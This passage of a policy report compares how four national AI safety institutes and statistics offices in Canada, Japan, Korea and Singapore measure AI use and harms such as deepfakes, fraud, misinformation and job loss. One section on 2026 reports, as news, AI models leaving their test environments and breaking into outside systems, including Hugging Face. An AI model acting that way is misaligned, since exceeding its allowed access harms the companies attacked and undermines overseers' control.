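The use of such systems nearly quadrupled in a year, though from a very low level. The survey does not show what the systems decide. One business may use AI to choose how many screws to order, while another uses it to reject job applicants, which is a decision about a person. Measuring the loss of human control would require a further question about whether an employee can overrule the system.

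### Workers, pace and jobs

Statistics Canada also surveys workers about their use of AI. In March 2026, 35.9% of workers had used generative AI in their job during the previous 12 months, and 41.6% had used some kind of AI or automation, according to *The Weekly Review, July 27 to 31, 2026* (Statistics Canada, 2026). These figures probably come from the first TechStat questions in the Labour Force Survey, the agency's main employment survey. The agency had promised results from those questions for summer 2026.

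HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that among workers who did not use generative AI, 56.0% said it had no application in their job, and 9.8% gave security, privacy, environmental or ethical concerns as a reason. The 9.8% figure measures worry among non-users and does not cover harm to people who use the technology.

An earlier source, the Canadian Survey on Working Conditions, had four rounds between September 2024 and July 2025. *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (Hahmann and Lovei, 2026) reports that use of generative AI at work rose from 17% in the first round to 30% in the last. The 35.9% from March 2026 seems to come from a different survey, so it may not be comparable. In hotels and restaurants, the share averaged 5% over the four rounds and was 16.3% in March 2026. Use in that sector may really have grown that quickly, or the two surveys may differ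 in whom they reached and how they asked.

In the working conditions survey, 16% of workers also said that automated software or computer procedures had determined the pace of their work. The share was 24% among those who used AI or automation. It was 42% among users of automated storage systems, which direct warehouse workers to the next shelf, but 23% among users of generative AI. Hahmann and Lovei suggest that generative AI more often plays a supporting role and that workers largely decide for themselves how to use it.

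The question isn't limited to AI, since an ordinary scheduling program can also set someone's pace of work. But the agency could ask it again in the same words, and if the share among machine learning users rose from its current 40%, that would be a sign that workers were losing control over their day.

AI's effect on employment is harder to measure than its use. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, compares jobs by how much of their work AI could do and whether it was likely to help the worker or take over the work. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025, employment generally grew in jobs both more and less exposed to AI.

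If employment grew by 4% in the exposed jobs and by 6% in the others, AI might explain the two-point gap, but so might American tariffs if they hit the exposed industries harder. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions, and some of the trends had started before AI tools were widely available. Repeating the comparison every year would help separate these causes, because the effect of AI should grow as more employers adopt it, while the effects of the pandemic should fade.

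### Misinformation without a question on AI

Outside TechStat, Statistics Canada has twice asked the public about misinformation. In 2025, 80% of Canadians suspected at least once a month that news or information they saw online was false or misleading, according to its *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (2026). That year, 61% were very or extremely concerned about online misinformation, compared with 59% in 2023.

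In the same survey, 47% said they found it harder to tell true from false than three years before, up from 44% in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures come from different surveys. Respondents in each survey also compare the present with a different year, so a repeat of 47% in 2027 would mean that nearly half the population had found it harder still.

Neither of these measures isolates AI. Statistics Canada mentions deepfakes as one reason for the difficulty, but a respondent may have been thinking of a politician's false statement or an old photograph with a new caption. The agency also points out that a group that reports seeing less misinformation may visit better websites or may be worse at spotting it.

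CIRA, the non-profit organisation that manages Canada's .ca web addresses, runs a longer series. *2026 Internet Trends* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,000 adult internet users and compares answers with earlier years, as far back as 2013, where possible. The questions cover generative AI, online harassment, harmful content and misinformation. CIRA found that 56% of Canadians were concerned about generative AI in 2026 and 26% were excited about it. However, the questions about AI and harmful content come under separate headings, and an online panel represents the population less reliably than Statistics Canada's samples do.

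### What TechStat leaves out

TechStat's five subjects do not include harm. The closest item is trust in AI, for which the government so far relies on outside research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cited a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems.

| Possible effect of AI | Closest official figure in Canada | What is missing |
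|---|---|---|
| Deception by deepfakes or chatbots | 80% see suspected misinformation every month | Whether AI made it, and whether anyone believed it or lost money |
| Dependence on chatbots | 35.9% of workers use generative AI | Use at home, emotional reliance and failed attempts to cut down |
| Loss of human say in decisions | About 2.6% of businesses have AI-based decision systems | What the systems decide, and whether people can appeal |
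| Loss of jobs | Employment trends by exposure to AI | A way to separate AI from other causes |

Some of these gaps may close. TechStat will survey Canadians as users of technology as well as workers, and its questionnaire could cover chatbot use at home. The agency also plans new business statistics from 2027 on the "benefits and challenges" of AI. But businesses are likely to report challenges such as cost or a shortage of skilled staff, and applicants whom their software wrongly rejected will not be surveyed.

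There is a decent argument for measuring use first, because a harm is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were exposed to it. If 2% of adults say a chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice, it matters a great deal whether 4% or 40% had asked one for medical advice. TechStat could supply a similar exposure figure for CIFAR's experiment on repeated political conversations.

### Surveys in Japan, Korea and Singapore

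Japan's communications ministry publishes an annual white paper with results from an online survey. In the 2025 edition, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, up from 9.1% a year earlier. Unlike IPA's survey, this one includes people who don't use AI.

Korea has a much larger survey. The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency question people in about 25,000 households every year about how they use the internet. The share who had used generative AI rose from 17.6% in 2023 to 33.3% in 2024. The two bodies also run a yearly survey on the digital divide, which compares older people, people with disabilities and other groups with the general population. Such a survey could show who is being left behind as services move to AI, which can happen without any system malfunctioning.

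In Singapore, IMDA's yearly report on the digital economy covers businesses. The share of small and medium-sized companies using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger companies rose from 44% to 62.5%. A companion report covers residents' digital skills and access to technology.

These headline figures all measure AI use, and the three countries' figures are not comparable with one another or with Canada's. Japan's and Korea's cover people, while Singapore's cover companies. Japan's and Korea's also differ in method, which matters because an online panel tends to miss the people least likely to use AI.

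### Official counts of particular harms

The Korean police provide the clearest example of an official count that separates out AI. They recorded 180 cases of deepfake sex crime in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Part of the increase must be real, because the tools had become easier to use. But in August 2024 the press exposed groups on the messaging service Telegram that shared such images, and the police began a crackdown. More victims presumably came forward, and more officers were looking. That autumn the National Assembly also made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, so the later figures cover more types of behaviour. A yearly survey of victims would help separate a real rise from a rise in reporting, as it would for reports to the Korean institute's planned portal.

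Korea's National Election Commission also counts election deepfakes. Since January 2024, Korean law has banned them in campaigns during the 90 days before a vote. The commission dealt with 388 cases before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. These totals count posts rather than voters, and they depend on how hard the commission's staff searched. A presidential race also attracts more attention than a parliamentary one, so it would be fairer to compare the 2025 total with that of the next presidential election.

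Fraud figures are less helpful, although fraud is among the harms the institutes mention most. The police in Singapore and Japan and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre publish regular figures, but their main categories are based on the trick used, such as phishing, a fake job or a relative in trouble. A caller who imitates a grandson with cloned audio goes into the same category as one who uses his own voice. Victims often can't tell which it was, so adding an AI checkbox to the police form would produce a rather unreliable number.

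Online safety regulators might do better because they can ask platforms what they removed and why. In November 2025 Singapore's parliament passed a law to set up an Online Safety Commission to help victims of online abuse, including people targeted with faked images or recordings. Singapore could require the commission to publish a separate count of complaints about synthetic content every year, and Canada could include a similar duty in its promised online safety laws.

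### How the sources fare against the four conditions

All the sources in the table publish their results, so it covers only the other three conditions.

| Source | Effect or use | Same measure repeated | Owner and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechStat, Canada | Use, with some effects on businesses and jobs | Promised at regular intervals | Statistics Canada, budget for six years and beyond |
| Business conditions survey, Canada | Mostly use | Every spring since 2024 | Statistics Canada |
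| Misinformation questions, Canada | An effect on society, but not specifically of AI | 2023 and 2025, in different surveys | Statistics Canada |
| Internet survey, Canada | Use and worries | Yearly | CIRA, outside government |
| White paper, Japan | Use | Yearly | Communications ministry |
| Internet survey, Korea | Use | Yearly | Science ministry and its agency |
| Digital economy report, Singapore | Use by companies | Yearly | IMDA |
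| Police count of sexual deepfakes, Korea | Reported harm | Yearly, but the law and reporting changed | National police |

TechStat comes closest to passing. It has a named owner, several years of funding, public results and a schedule, and its work on productivity and jobs concerns effects on the economy. It does not fully pass yet because the agency has only just begun, and the part it has repeated, the business question, measures use. Canada could have sustained monitoring of AI's effects on jobs within two or three years, but it has not started monitoring deception, dependence or loss of control.

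The Korean police count, by contrast, has a permanent institution responsible for it and covers a harm that AI clearly causes, but a change in the total is hard to interpret.

### Do the institutes take part?

None of the four institutes appears to design these surveys, supply questions for them or use their results regularly. Canada's institute is part of the industry department, which is in the same ministerial portfolio as Statistics Canada, but Statistics Canada describes TechStat without mentioning the institute.

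In Korea, the National Information Society Agency helps run the internet survey and also houses the AI Policy Center, which gives the centre easier access to the data than the institute has. In Singapore, IMDA publishes the digital economy report and helps run the institute, so it could add questions about emotional dependency, an interest of the institute, to a questionnaire without negotiating with another body. Japan's institute took figures on the public from an advertising company when it studied AI's effects in 2025.

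Canada could try this cheaply. The 80% figure on misinformation has a margin of error of about 1.05 percentage points, which corresponds to a simple random sample of:

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.0105² ≈ 5,600

That is more than the 3,830 people needed to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. If Canada's institute wrote one question on deepfake fraud and Statistics Canada included it in the same survey every year, the existing sample would be large enough to detect a change of that size.

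## What explains how the four institutes have used their remits?

None of the four institutes has started a regular survey of AI's effects, and none seems to have helped design the official surveys that exist. Their work in their first years otherwise differed. Canada's institute funded university research, Japan's wrote guides, Korea's tested models, and Singapore's tested models in many languages. The explanation for the lack of surveys has to apply in all four countries, so it can't also explain why the institutes' other work differed.

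Published comparisons of the institutes are of limited help because they were written early. Araujo and colleagues wrote before Korea's institute opened and had little information on Canada's or Singapore's. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *The global AI safety institute network, explained* in September 2024. That comparison draws partly on interviews but leaves out Canada and Korea, which had announced few details by then.

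### No instruction to measure

The simplest explanation is that nobody told the institutes to measure AI's effects. Writing for Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the mandates of the network's institutes include "no post-deployment monitoring" and no measurement of effects on the people AI systems score and serve.

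The four institutes may do more than their governments ordered. Korea's institute lists assessing AI's impact on jobs and society among its responsibilities, and Singapore's lists studies of societal impact. Yet these two are not ahead of Canada's and Japan's institutes in measuring such effects, so the wording of a remit isn't decisive. An institute can also begin regular work without a specific order. No law seems to have required Korea's institute to rank keywords from foreign news every quarter, for example.

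A government order may still help keep a measurement going. Statistics Canada has a government assignment to track AI's effects, a budget and a promised schedule. An institute director who starts a survey on her own initiative can drop it when more urgent work arrives, and nobody outside the institute will have grounds to complain.

### Trust for the sake of adoption

Ministers in Canada and Singapore have said that safety work should help people adopt AI. When Canada's institute opened, François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, said users needed to "feel that this new technology is safe and secure" (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). He expected trust to encourage adoption, which would raise productivity. His successor on AI, Evan Solomon, told the Senate of Canada in April 2026 that "adoption moves at the speed of trust".

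The directors of the CIFAR programme reason similarly. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Catherine Régis said in Lowey's article. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to civil aviation, which would never have grown if passengers had not trusted the safeguards. The other two institutes have a similar purpose. Korea's promised to help companies compete, and Japan's aims to have AI spread smoothly through each industry.

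This purpose probably influenced which problems the institutes studied. Melika Carroll of Cohere, the Canadian AI company, told Hemmadi that start-ups would be more willing to submit their products for testing if the tests covered things customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. An institute that depends on companies to volunteer therefore has a reason to test for those things. But customers may care little about harm to people who never use the product, such as a pensioner who loses their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice.

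The same purpose explains the missing surveys less well. If adoption depends on whether people think AI is safe, a government should want to know every year how many people think so and whether they are right. Canada's enthusiasm for adoption did lead Statistics Canada to take regular measurements, though mostly of how many businesses and workers use AI, so it seems to have affected what the government measures more than whether it measures anything.

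Teo's comparison with aviation also supports more monitoring than she proposed. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, but they also investigate accidents and publish accident rates, which show whether flying has become safer. In her account, the Singaporean institute tests models, which corresponds to certification.

A more suspicious version of this explanation, that governments promoting AI would rather not have figures on the harm it does, may be true, but the only evidence for it is the absence of the figures. Solomon has spoken often about harm to children, and his government pays for research on misinformation.

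### What each host already knew how to do

Organisations tend to keep doing what their staff are good at, which explains the differences between the institutes well. CIFAR awards research grants, so much of the Canadian programme is grants. Japan's IPA works with companies on standards and security, and the institute inside it produced guides and testing software. Korea's engineers at ETRI built tests, while Singapore gave its institute's work to university researchers who already worked on privacy and trustworthy systems.

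A lack of survey experience best explains the missing surveys in Korea, because ETRI is an engineering laboratory and another agency helps run the national internet survey. It explains them less well elsewhere. Japan's institute could have drawn on the experience of IPA, which has twice surveyed people who use AI at work. IMDA, which shares the work of Singapore's institute, publishes yearly figures on companies' use of AI. Canada's industry department is in the same ministerial portfolio as Statistics Canada.

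The Centre for Future Generations argues that governments may gain speed and flexibility by building a new institute, while those that convert an existing body can use its established processes and expertise. Singapore's institute is the only one of the four converted from an existing body, and the think tank credited it with red-teaming an advanced model by 2024. But Singapore, like the other three, ended up without a survey.

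Governments also chose the hosts. A cabinet that mainly wanted a yearly measure of deepfake fraud would probably not have chosen an electronics laboratory to produce it. The choice of host may therefore result from what ministers wanted rather than be a separate cause.

### Money, staff and company data

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the network's institutes at US$10 million and their staffs at a few dozen people. Régis sees no easy solution to the gap between public and private spending. In early 2025, Amazon's chief executive expected capital spending of about US$25 billion a quarter. At that rate, about US$11 million an hour, CIFAR's C$27 million (about US$19 million at the time) would have covered less than two hours.

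That gap matters a great deal for research that needs the same computers as the companies use. Nicolas Papernot, the programme's other director, said Canada's C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat". But the cost of a survey does not depend on how much Amazon spends. At C$100 per respondent, a yearly survey of 3,830 Canadians would take less than 4% of the extra annual funding that the June strategy could provide, but it would cost almost four times as much as one of CIFAR's C$100,000 Catalyst grants. The size of individual grants is therefore a more plausible obstacle in Canada than total funding. Japan and Singapore have not published the separate budgets needed for the same check.

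Staff shortages may be more serious. Japan's and Korea's institutes each have around 30 people and no team of survey specialists. They could hire a contractor, as the Japanese institute did for its 2025 study, but someone would still have to choose the questions, check the sample and defend the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that skills develop in response to "funded demand", because people learn to do evaluations once someone has to pay for them. Their argument is about audits in poorer countries, but it would apply just as well to survey work in Ottawa or Tokyo.

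Companies' control of data is the strongest part of this explanation. *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, pointed out that large companies would have to share their models if Canada's institute was to evaluate them. Companies would also have to share records of what people ask chatbots. An institute can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but it can't buy other people's conversations. That helps explain why the institutes test models and don't study how people use them. It doesn't explain why they don't run household surveys, which need no company's permission.

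Researchers also find many of these effects hard to measure. In its account of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the Singapore AI Safety Institute compares advanced AI with electricity and the internet, and calls its effects "diffuse and difficult to study". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had called assessing and forecasting these effects one of the most central goals of risk assessment. AI's effect on political polarisation is hard to measure because AI is one influence among many, but it is much easier to find out whether a stranger has used a relative's cloned voice to ask someone for money.

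### The turn to security in 2026

Several AI models got into outside computer systems during tests in 2026. According to Lee, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and in September Anthropic disclosed four incidents with its Claude models. An institute with 30 people might reasonably set aside all its other work to focus on this problem.

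Canada's government responded by proposing an international body. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the world could use something like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities. Days later, Solomon discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts and said it would evaluate AI models before their release, as The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

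When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to planned rules for chatbots and to C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). The C$150 million is three times the founding budget of Canada's institute. On 3 December he was still calling for a board "very quickly", because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

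The financial model would allow for more than Solomon described. Every year, the Financial Stability Board collects figures from many countries on lending outside ordinary banks, because risk can build up across a system even when each firm looks sound. A board that only tested models before release would have no comparable figures.

At a summit in Barbados in November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for independent evaluations of powerful AI systems and for countries to be open about serious incidents and near misses, so that they could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Reports of near misses would help engineers, but they would not show how common a harm is among the public.

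The break-ins came too late to explain the institutes' early choices. By July 2026, Canada's and Korea's institutes had existed for about 20 months, Singapore's for 26 and Japan's for 29, and none had announced a repeated survey of the public. Korea's institute even sought more information from the public after the break-ins, when it began collecting reports from citizens in November.

Politicians can turn an institute towards security without any such incident. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes two changes within 15 months that moved the British institute's mandate from AI safety in a broad sense to national security. The second came in February 2025, long before the break-ins. Security could still displace work on AI's effects on society, especially in Canada, which renewed its partnership with Britain in October with security as the main theme, and in Japan,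 where the proposed duties for companies mostly concern attacks.

### A division of labour with statistics offices

Governments may also have left this work to others on purpose. The best evidence is Canada's June 2026 strategy, in which the government assigned the tracking of AI's economic and social effects to Statistics Canada and model evaluations to the institute.

Solomon had answered senators along the same lines two months earlier. One senator cited Statistics Canada's finding that employment was growing much more slowly among Canadians aged 15 to 29 than among older people, and asked what Solomon would do about entry-level jobs. Solomon talked about training, adoption rates and a study by Deloitte and the Vector Institute, but didn't mention the safety institute. When another senator asked how the government would stop chatbots from manipulating young people, Solomon named the institute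 as part of the answer.

However, Canada funded its institute in the 2024 budget and announced Statistics Canada's TechStat programme only in the 2025 budget, so the institute can't have left surveys to a programme that didn't exist yet, although it may have expected Statistics Canada to do similar work. The division of work is also incomplete, because neither the institute nor TechStat measures chatbots' influence on teenagers, which Solomon describes as the institute's responsibility.

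Korea's law is similar, with separate articles for the institute, the AI policy centre and official statistics. In Japan, by contrast, the institute concluded in 2025 that somebody should investigate the actual damage from AI-made misinformation, but no ministry seems to have done so. If a plan to divide the work had existed, the institute would presumably have named the responsible office. Singapore doesn't appear to have announced such a plan either, and IMDA is involved on both sides of the work.

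### Should the institutes do the measuring?

Leaving the measuring to other bodies could be the right decision, even if nobody planned it. Araujo and colleagues' case for small specialist institutes supports it. Several other public bodies can run a survey, but few can check whether a new model can break into a hospital's network. Solomon expressed the same priority with the word "urgent".

Duplication also has drawbacks. Statistics Canada and the Privacy Commissioner already publish different figures on business use of AI. If the institute ran a third survey, ministers might have another figure to choose from, and people who receive too many questionnaires stop answering them.

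But the duplication argument also applies to model testing. Araujo and colleagues doubted that each additional institute doing general evaluations would add as much as the one before, and suggested that countries specialise. They thought Canada could concentrate on research and Japan on governing the supply of computing power. Singapore has specialised in testing across languages. A country could just as well specialise in measuring AI's effects on its population, which no institute in the network has done.

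Critics of the narrow approach believe that model tests are not enough on their own. Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that testing a model in isolation reveals too little about its effects in the many places where people use it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) similarly argues for examining social effects alongside technical performance, because a model with excellent benchmark scores may still spread stereotypes or depend on content moderators whose work harms them.

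Neither argument requires an institute to run its own survey. The better reason to involve an institute is that statisticians may not know what AI has recently become able to do. Suppose an institute finds in January that cheap software can now hold a ten-minute phone conversation in a cloned voice. A statistics office that wrote its questionnaire the previous autumn might ask only about fake videos. It would find no increase in fraud of that kind, and a minister could conclude that deepfake fraud was under control while people were losing money over the phone.

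Someone also has to combine data on social effects with the institutes' test results, and none of the four governments has clearly given anyone that job. If a survey shows that the share of adults who lost money to an impersonator has risen from 2% to 3%, AI is only one possible cause. If an institute's tests show that voice-cloning services began accepting many more suspicious requests that year, AI becomes a more likely cause. If the services were as strict as before, investigators should look harder at other causes, such as a leak of phone numbers. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommends this sort of exchange, saying that forecasts of AI's impact should change in response to field tests and usage data.

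Araujo and colleagues accept that some overlap can be useful, because an institute may add expertise or help other agencies build their own. Supplying two or three questions a year and comparing the answers with test results would take a few people rather than a new department. Small teams and duplicate surveys are good reasons for an institute not to become a second statistics office, but they are weak objections to this smaller role.

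### What four cases can and cannot separate

| Explanation for the missing surveys | Canada | Japan | Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order to measure | Fits | Fits | Fits, though the institute set itself a related task | Fits, though the institute set itself a related task |
| Adoption as the purpose | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Host unfamiliar with surveys | Partly | Fails | Fits | Partly |
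| Too little money | Fits single grants, not the total | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Security after the break-ins | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Work left to statistics offices | Fits from 2025 | No sign of a plan | Partly | No sign of a plan |

The result was the same in all four countries, so a factor missing in one of them can't have been necessary for it. This rules out the break-ins as the original cause, as well as a shared plan to leave the work to statistics offices. It also shows that an institute can go without a survey even when its host knows how to run one. Each of these factors could still have contributed in a particular country.

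Comparing the four countries cannot separate the effect of having no order to monitor AI's effects from that of the aim of promoting AI adoption, since both were present in all four. Statistics Canada regularly measures AI use for the same government as the Canadian institute, under a strategy with the same aim, so the aim of adoption does not prevent measurement. But the agency has an assignment to measure and a large staff of statisticians, while the institute has neither, and one comparison cannot show which made the difference.

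All four institutes are less than three years old. Their age helps explain why they have no trend data, but it is a weaker explanation for why they have not run a first survey. TechStat started at the end of 2025, and Statistics Canada had already published figures on workers' use of generative AI by July 2026.

The next two years may provide better evidence of whether money or the lack of a requirement has held the institutes back. Canada has promised its institute more money without clearly telling it to measure AI's effects on society, so if the institute then ran a survey of those effects, that would suggest money had been the obstacle. Japan may expand its institute's role by law. If the Diet required the institute to measure harm to the public, and it began to do so with the same host and a similar budget, the earlier lack of a requirement would look like the main reason it had not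 done so before.
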